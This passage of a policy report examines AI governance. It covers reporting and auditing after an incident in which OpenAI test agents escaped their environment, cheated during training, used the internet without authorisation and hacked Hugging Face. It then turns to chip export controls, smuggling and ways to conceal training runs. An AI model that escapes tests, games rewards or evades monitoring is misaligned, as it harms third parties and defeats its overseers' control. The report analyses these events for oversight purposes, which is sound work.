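Even if the duty had applied, it would not have warned anyone about the July attack. The fifteen-day deadline, counted from 20 July, would have fallen on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI told the public. A duty to report that a model has escaped its test environment, whether or not it has hurt anyone, could have given an earlier warning. If the fifteen days had been counted from what the team saw in late May, the state would have heard by mid-June, about a month before the attack.

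OpenAI might also have broken SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is investigating the hack. The highest fine is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. For comparison, Wijk and colleagues used $400,000 worth of free computing credits in their short investigation. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

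### New York, Illinois and an amendment from OpenAI

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Delaney and colleagues describe its text as substantially identical to SB 53's, and it contains the same duties on internal use. The governor announced on signing it that companies would have to report incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than SB 53's. The shorter deadline makes no difference for incidents that companies don't have to report.

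The New York bill was once broader. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that California had narrowed its duty to report hacking to cases of physical harm, while New York's bill also covered potential harm. New York later amended the bill.

Illinois took a different approach with SB 315, which KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes as the first American law to require outside safety auditors. An auditor can investigate before anyone gets hurt and could ask, for example, whether a company monitors its models during tests as well as after release. A July 2025 version of California's SB 53 included annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law left them out.

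State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed stronger rules in SB 1047, which would have required annual audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener believes it would have covered the July attack. Representative Ro Khanna told Mission Local that he didn't regret opposing it, because he thinks the federal government should regulate AI. The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law.

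OpenAI's leaders had also opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026 the company asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wants the law to require developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack closely fits that description, and the requirement addresses the main reason nobody reported the attack sooner, which was that OpenAI had not noticed it. But a company could monitor its models and keep the results to itself, so a legislature would have to require reporting too.

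### What companies could disclose

Charnock and colleagues think developers should disclose the capabilities, use, safety measures and governance of their internal models. For instance, a company would report how long its models typically work without human direction, what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and roughly how many employees have access. They suggest updating test scores after each major change to a model, and at least every 90 days.

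The July case suggests that such disclosures are useful only if they specify what the company does not monitor. Before the attack, OpenAI was monitoring the written reasoning of models in many of its most important training runs and in most of its internal coding work. It could have truthfully said that it "monitors its internal models," even though the monitoring did not cover the evaluations that led to the attack.

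Delaney and colleagues propose that a company write a report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would cover both models that misbehave on their own and employees who misuse them, and the company would assess the means, motive and opportunity for each.

OpenAI had evidence of means, motive and opportunity before July, but had not put it together. The hacking tests measured the model's means. As for motive, OpenAI later found that the agents had increasingly learned to cheat during a training run that contributed to the prototype, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. The unauthorised internet access in May showed that they had the opportunity. A written report might have forced one person to consider all the evidence together, but only if someone had examined the training data in time.

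### Auditors and evaluators inside companies

A company that writes its own report can leave out embarrassing facts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that independent auditors with secure access to confidential information check developers' claims. The audits would cover internal models, security and how the company makes safety decisions, as well as the products it sells.

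Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the next, a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential material and examine the company as a whole. At the top level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say nobody can yet carry out audits at the two highest levels.

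Another problem is that an auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial ties, restricting moves between audit firms and AI companies, and creating a body to oversee the auditors.

An evaluator who works inside a company could notice problems between audits. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. There was already some evidence that such evaluators can be useful, since David Rein of METR had spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

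The METR and Redwood investigation at OpenAI shows both the value and the limits of investigating a company at its invitation. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. They took no payment except computing credits.

But OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May. It could also remove any confidential information from their report. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes, and Mission Local reports that they agreed not to examine whether the company had acted properly on what it knew. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they couldn't check its claims.

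Wijk and colleagues also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this influenced some of their decisions about editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. A legal right of entry would mostly remove that pressure, because the company could not respond by refusing access.

METR later proposed that companies track such incidents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, METR wants the investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR had already documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping tests or faking results.

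### A guide for rivals and spies

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything about their internal models. A rival that learned how much computing power a company gives a new model could infer the company's research strategy and speed up its own work. Details of safeguards could help a spy avoid them. Charnock and colleagues add that the same details could help a misaligned model, since models can also read what companies publish.

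These arguments support confidentiality, but they don't justify hiding information from a regulator. Charnock and colleagues think most of the risk disappears if companies publish summaries and give sensitive details only to regulators and trusted outsiders. Delaney and colleagues would have a company describe its defences against disloyal employees in a confidential annex, because such an employee could use the description as a guide.

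California law already works this way. The emergency office's reports to the legislature must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, according to the text on the legal site Counsel Stack.

Confidential reporting has its own drawbacks. A regulator that holds several companies' security plans becomes an attractive target for thieves, and it needs staff who can tell a good plan from a bad one. The public also has to trust an official's judgement that the company is handling the risk well. But regulators could publish some facts, such as how many incidents each company has reported and whether it has fixed the cause, without helping a thief.

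Describing a weakness is also much less dangerous once a company has fixed it. Hugging Face published a technical account on 29 July that included lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's 37-page report, published four weeks later, contained no code and fewer technical details, according to Forlini. It also left out the instructions that researchers had given the agents. Outsiders would need to see these to judge how far they encouraged the attack.

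### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted the prototype after the attack and stopped its researchers from using it. It has also been building more isolated test environments and training its models to stop when a task turns out to be impossible. It paused some training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its report in August.

OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Severe alerts go to researchers and security engineers. If the person responding can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, the on-call staff investigated an alert and decided the test could continue.

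OpenAI tested its new monitoring on the records of the attack and concluded that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the same incident, so the test gives little idea of how well the monitoring would catch new kinds of misbehaviour.

Outsiders can't confirm that the monitoring runs on every test it should cover, or that staff pause a valuable experiment after 30 minutes. They also don't know how many other unreleased models OpenAI has, or whether there are other undiscovered intrusions. No independent party has established what OpenAI's managers knew in May and June. Members of Congress asked for key records and got little, according to Mission Local, but Alabama's attorney general has sent a subpoena, which OpenAI can't simply decline.

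## Chip controls and undeclared training runs

Outsiders can't count the models a developer keeps to itself, but they have a better chance of counting its chips, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips and very few companies can make them.

### Why governments start with chips

Nvidia designs most leading AI chips, and TSMC makes them using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. The chips also need fast memory from one of three manufacturers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that this concentration makes computing power easier to govern than data or algorithms. It adds that large installations are visible, sellers can refuse a customer, and anyone can measure the quantity sold.

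The quantity is large. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip launched in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Training uses perhaps 40% of that, because the chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. A run of 10²⁶ operations (FLOP) that lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, therefore needs

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips.

American companies have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to China since October 2022. The rules rate each chip by its total processing performance (TPP), its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The controls start at a TPP of 4,800, or lower for some densely built chips, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025).

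The United States has loosened some chip controls as well as tightened them. In January 2026, the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export certain chips to China and began reviewing applications case by case (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

### The rule on renting

A Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them in another country. In January 2025 the analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was already a top customer of Oracle and Google. He also said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centres in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies.

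BIS, the American export-control bureau, announced a rule against this on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, which suggests that BIS was not the keenest supporter. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

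Chip exporters have to find out who their customers' clients are. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that an exporter must collect a data centre's own checks on its clients, including who owns them. If the data centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation. The rule also covers indirect use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the example of a customer from an unrestricted country that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

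The duty continues after delivery. A data centre in, say, Thailand that starts renting to a Chinese company next year will need permission for chips it already owns. Centres that were serving such companies above the threshold before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The only exception is for systems that solely recommend products or content.

A second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. Holland & Knight says shipments to the United Arab Emirates now require a licence too, except for preapproved companies.

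The bureau also claims that some of this renting was already illegal. Since 2023, companies have needed a licence to export chips "for an entity" based in China. The bureau now reads that phrase as covering any Chinese company that uses more than half of a foreign data centre's computing power. It invites companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims "contestable". According to WilmerHale, the bureau had previously advised that providing computing power wasn't an export. A company that relied on that advice would have a good argument in court.

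### What 12 million TPP can train

The National Law Review article works out that it takes 758 H100 chips to pass the threshold:

758 × 15,832 = 12,000,656 TPP.

At 40% use, those chips do about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the time they need is

At 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or about ten years, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about one year.

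Newer chips make little difference, because the threshold is based on total computing power rather than the number of chips. It takes only 334 of Nvidia's B200s to exceed it, and together they are about as fast as 758 H100s. Training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers could roughly halve the training times.

So the rule stops a Chinese company from renting enough computing in one place for a frontier run without a licence, but it leaves room for a good deal else. DeepSeek reported that pre-training V3 took about 2.66 million hours of chip time on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. On 758 chips that is

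2,660,000 ÷ 758 ≈ 3,500 hours, or just under five months.

Anyone who already knew how to build V3 could therefore train it again without passing the threshold. Working out how to build it would take much longer, because it would require many experiments.

A company can also rent from several data centres. The threshold treats "linked" centres, which share work over a network, as one. Splitting a single run among ten sites would therefore violate the rule's intent and probably its wording, but each operator would see only its own part of the run. The rule would allow ten separate experiments at ten unconnected sites.

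The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, since a chip installed there was never exported. It also doesn't require anyone to report a training run. An exporter has to know who uses the chips and how many they use, but what they use them for doesn't matter, except for recommender systems. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS says one purpose of the rule is to stop the training of advanced models. A licence requirement may prevent some of that training, but it won't reveal a secret run by an American company or by a Chinese one with its own chips.

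### What the courts have established about smuggling

Smuggled chips escape all of these limits. The largest American smuggling cases are at different stages, and most of the biggest sums involved are still only alleged.

| Case | Value | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | At least $160 million | The company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Servers from Super Micro, California | About $2.5 billion, alleged | One of three defendants pleaded guilty in October 2026 |
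| Earthmade Computer, California | Over $300 million, alleged | Arrest in October 2026 |

Alan Hao Hsu, the owner of Hao Global, admitted exporting or trying to export H100 and H200 chips with false shipping papers. His business received more than $50 million from China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Prosecutors allege that workers for another man replaced Nvidia's labels in American warehouses with labels naming an invented company, "SANDKYAN". $160 million buys about 5,300 chips at $30,000 each, seven times as many as the November threshold allows.

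Fortune (2026) reported that the Super Micro defendants, who include a company co-founder, allegedly sent servers to Chinese buyers through a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors didn't accuse Super Micro itself. Ting-Wei Sun, the contractor who pleaded guilty, helped set up dummy servers and lied to a Commerce Department officer who came to inspect the real ones, according to the indictment described in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The real servers had already gone to China. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters that surveillance video showed workers using hair dryers to move labels from real servers to dummies.

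In the third case, the owner of Earthmade allegedly shipped servers to Malaysia and Singapore and then on to China, according to AFP's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026). Shipping the servers to Malaysia and Singapore needed no licence in 2023 and 2024, but the new rule requires one. The rule would hinder an honest exporter with a dishonest customer more than someone prepared to forge the paperwork.

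Prison terms for chip export offences can be short. In June 2026, a court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

Court cases only include smugglers who were caught. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If the median is roughly right, the chips smuggled that year could supply four or five training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at the same time. At the low end, they could supply one such run only if it took most of a year.

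### Megaspeed

The dispute that led to the November rule centred on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. According to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, Megaspeed began in 2023 as the offshore unit of a Chinese gaming and cloud company. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* cites a Bloomberg review of trade records, which found that Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment. It reportedly rented much of this to Alibaba.

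Megaspeed faces two accusations. One is that it let Chinese companies use chips in Southeast Asia, which many lawyers thought was legal before November. The other, more serious one is that it shipped chips to China. US authorities suspect it did, but by late November 2026 they had charged nobody at Megaspeed. The company says it obeys American export law.

The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company in June 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to it that month, according to DTL's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). Commerce did not add Megaspeed to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, until 23 November 2026, almost two years after the investigation began. That was enough time for six consecutive 100-day training runs on chips the company already had.

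Things sped up only after a scandal. That month, news organisations reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him and whom some American officials suspected of spying for China. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* notes that officials disagreed about the evidence and that investigators had reached no conclusion. China called the accusation groundless. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November and returned on the day the US blacklisted Megaspeed.

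NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that the administration had resisted further controls on foreign access until then. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that President Trump suggested his Commerce Secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the delay was due to diplomacy rather than a lack of information.

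Commerce also listed six other companies, including a unit of Alibaba, which called its listing "erroneous". A listing doesn't recover any chips, but the companies may lose some business because Malaysia said it would tell its data centres not to serve them.

### Thresholds for declaring a run

A training run is undeclared if the developer doesn't report it to an authority that has a right to know about it. Three sets of rules have singled out models for official attention based on the amount of computing used to train them.

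| Rule | Threshold | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report its training plans, security and test results to the government |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission within two weeks, and assess and reduce serious risks |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, including later training | Publish information about new models; the largest companies must also publish a safety framework |

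California's law doesn't require a company to announce a training run when it starts. A company could train a model well above 10²⁶ FLOP and keep it for months before the public heard of it, though a large developer would still have to send summaries of internal-use risks to the state.

All three rely on developers to calculate their own training compute and report it. The American order also asked owners to report any cluster that could do 10²⁰ operations a second, about 100,000 H100s. Officials could then have compared the clusters with the declared runs, at least for the very largest developers.

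A fixed threshold also weakens with time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Suppose the amount required falls threefold each year. It then falls tenfold in

log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

A model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2026 would need only 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and 758 H100s could train it in a year. The November threshold would also have to fall to prevent the training of models with the same abilities.

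How fast this happens is uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual estimate, a halving every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. At those rates, a tenfold saving would take between 17 months and almost four years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) used a different method, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, and found somewhat faster progress than earlier studies, though broadly consistent with them.

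The average may also be wrong for small projects. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the gain since 2012 came from methods that help more as models get larger, and that small models had improved far more slowly than people assumed. A secret run on a few hundred chips may therefore be somewhat less worrying than the average suggests.

Regulators could lower the threshold every year or two, but they would then have to deal with many more organisations, most of them harmless. They could also test what models can do, as the EU's rules partly allow, but only if they know the models exist.

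### A draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, thinks AI much more capable than humans would probably kill everyone if companies built it with today's methods. In November 2025 its Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops further progress in general AI until it can proceed safely.

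The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of an existing model above 10²³. Developers could carry out runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP if they declared them and accepted monitoring. These limits are low. Pre-training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual estimate, so the treaty would forbid training a model like V3, which was free to download a year before the draft came out. People could keep using existing models.

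Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site that inspectors could monitor. The two limits fit together fairly well. Sixteen chips at 40% use do 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so an unregistered cluster would need

10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years,

to reach the banned level. But it could reach 10²² in 18 days, so small runs that should be declared could easily go unnoticed.

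Inspectors at the declared sites would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun samples of the work to check that the chips did what the owner claimed. The coalition would also monitor chip factories, so that new chips went straight onto the register. If a government suspected a hidden site, it could share its intelligence and ask for an inspection.

Scher and colleagues propose two responses to better algorithms. A technical body could lower the limits as methods improved, and the treaty would ban research that makes AI training much more efficient or violations harder to detect. The ban goes well beyond ordinary arms control because it covers ideas as well as equipment.

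Enforcement would start with diplomatic and economic pressure. As a last resort, members could sabotage or attack a project they believed was heading for superintelligence, even in a country that had never signed. The authors think the plan would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, but they admit the political will didn't exist. Governments adopting it a year later would also have to find the chips made since then.

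### Whether a state could hide a large project

The larger a training run is, the more there is to hide. The table assumes 100 days of training on H100s at 40% utilization and about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment.

| Training run | Chips | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 41 megawatts |
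| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |

A run at MIRI's limit would fit in part of an ordinary office building. In 2025, BIS told exporters to look more closely at data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, and even a 10²⁵ FLOP run needs less than that. Satellites and electricity records are therefore little help in finding runs of these sizes. A 400-megawatt site, by contrast, would use as much power as a city and would need substations and cooling equipment that are difficult to disguise.

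Sites in the middle of the table are hard to identify because a 40-megawatt site looks much like other data centres and factories. Suppose an analyst had to check 5,000 sites of that size in a large country and wrongly flagged just 1% of them. Inspectors would have to visit 50 innocent sites to be confident of finding a guilty one. These numbers are invented, but they suggest why analysts need other evidence besides satellite pictures.

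*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares ten methods, including satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data and whistleblowers, and describes ways to evade each one. For instance, a state could put chips underground or in an existing factory, or generate its own power.

Chip records should be better evidence, because factories record how many chips they make. But the range in Grunewald and Fist's estimate for 2024 is several times wider than the 29,000 chips needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so a treaty that began by counting all existing chips could miss enough for a secret project. New production would be easier to track if China also allowed inspectors into its factories.

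Informants can reveal an undeclared training run whatever the size of the building that houses it. A large project needs researchers, engineers and suppliers, and any one of them could inform a rival intelligence service. But loyalty or fear can keep people quiet, and He Jiankui's colleagues abroad raised no alarm about his gene-edited babies although nothing prevented them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) include whistleblowers and interviews among six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. They think states could eventually rely on the six together, after more research on the technical ones.

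Nobody has tested any of this against a state that was trying to hide a training run. A government with smuggled or domestically made chips could probably conceal a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and might well conceal one of 10²⁶. It would have much more trouble hiding a project that stayed at the frontier for several years, because the project would keep needing more chips, power and new staff.

### Objections to controlling computing

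A common worry about these controls is surveillance. MIRI's register would not cover home computers, because its threshold is sixteen H100s, which cost around half a million dollars, and inspectors can learn a good deal from power use without reading anyone's data. Banning certain research ideas is more intrusive, because a government has to watch what scientists write and say to each other. The November rule is milder but raises a similar privacy problem for businesses, since data centres must reveal their clients to the companies that sell them chips.

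Controls can also protect the companies that are already ahead. An American cloud company can build a data centre in Malaysia without a licence for its chips, but a Malaysian competitor can't. BIS can reply that American companies are easier to punish, and the main control on renting does apply to them. MIRI's cap applies to everyone equally, but developers that had already trained the best models could keep selling them while nobody was allowed to train competing models. Governments would probably have to regulate prices or access if the cap lasted long.

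Distributed training makes clusters harder to find. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on computers spread over three continents. The run used about 6 × 10²² FLOP, well below the level MIRI would ban. To reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, someone would have to link 19 unregistered clusters of 16 chips, which doesn't sound especially difficult. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 1,800 such clusters, all hidden and frequently exchanging data. Distributed training therefore makes a low limit much easier to evade than a high one, but governments have more reason to set low limits as algorithms improve.

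The most damaging objection is that governments don't enforce the rules they already have. An inspector in the Super Micro case was shown dummy servers, and Megaspeed stayed off the Entity List for most of two years while ministers argued. One remedy is to have chips report roughly where they are, for example based on how long they take to answer a signal from a known server. A Senate bill would ask the Commerce Department to track chips, according to Global News. Tracking would have exposed a swapped label quickly, but it doesn't reveal who is renting a chip that stays where it should.

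It also can't make a government act. China's foreign ministry called the November rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised to protect China's interests, so each new control strains diplomatic relations. Enforcing a treaty could do much more harm, because a member that found a secret run in a nuclear-armed state would have to choose between sanctions that might come too late and an attack that might start a war. Supporters of MIRI's draft reply that a state would be less tempted to cheat if it also believed that superintelligence would kill its own people. That belief would do more than inspections to preserve the treaty, but neither government has shown much sign of holding it.
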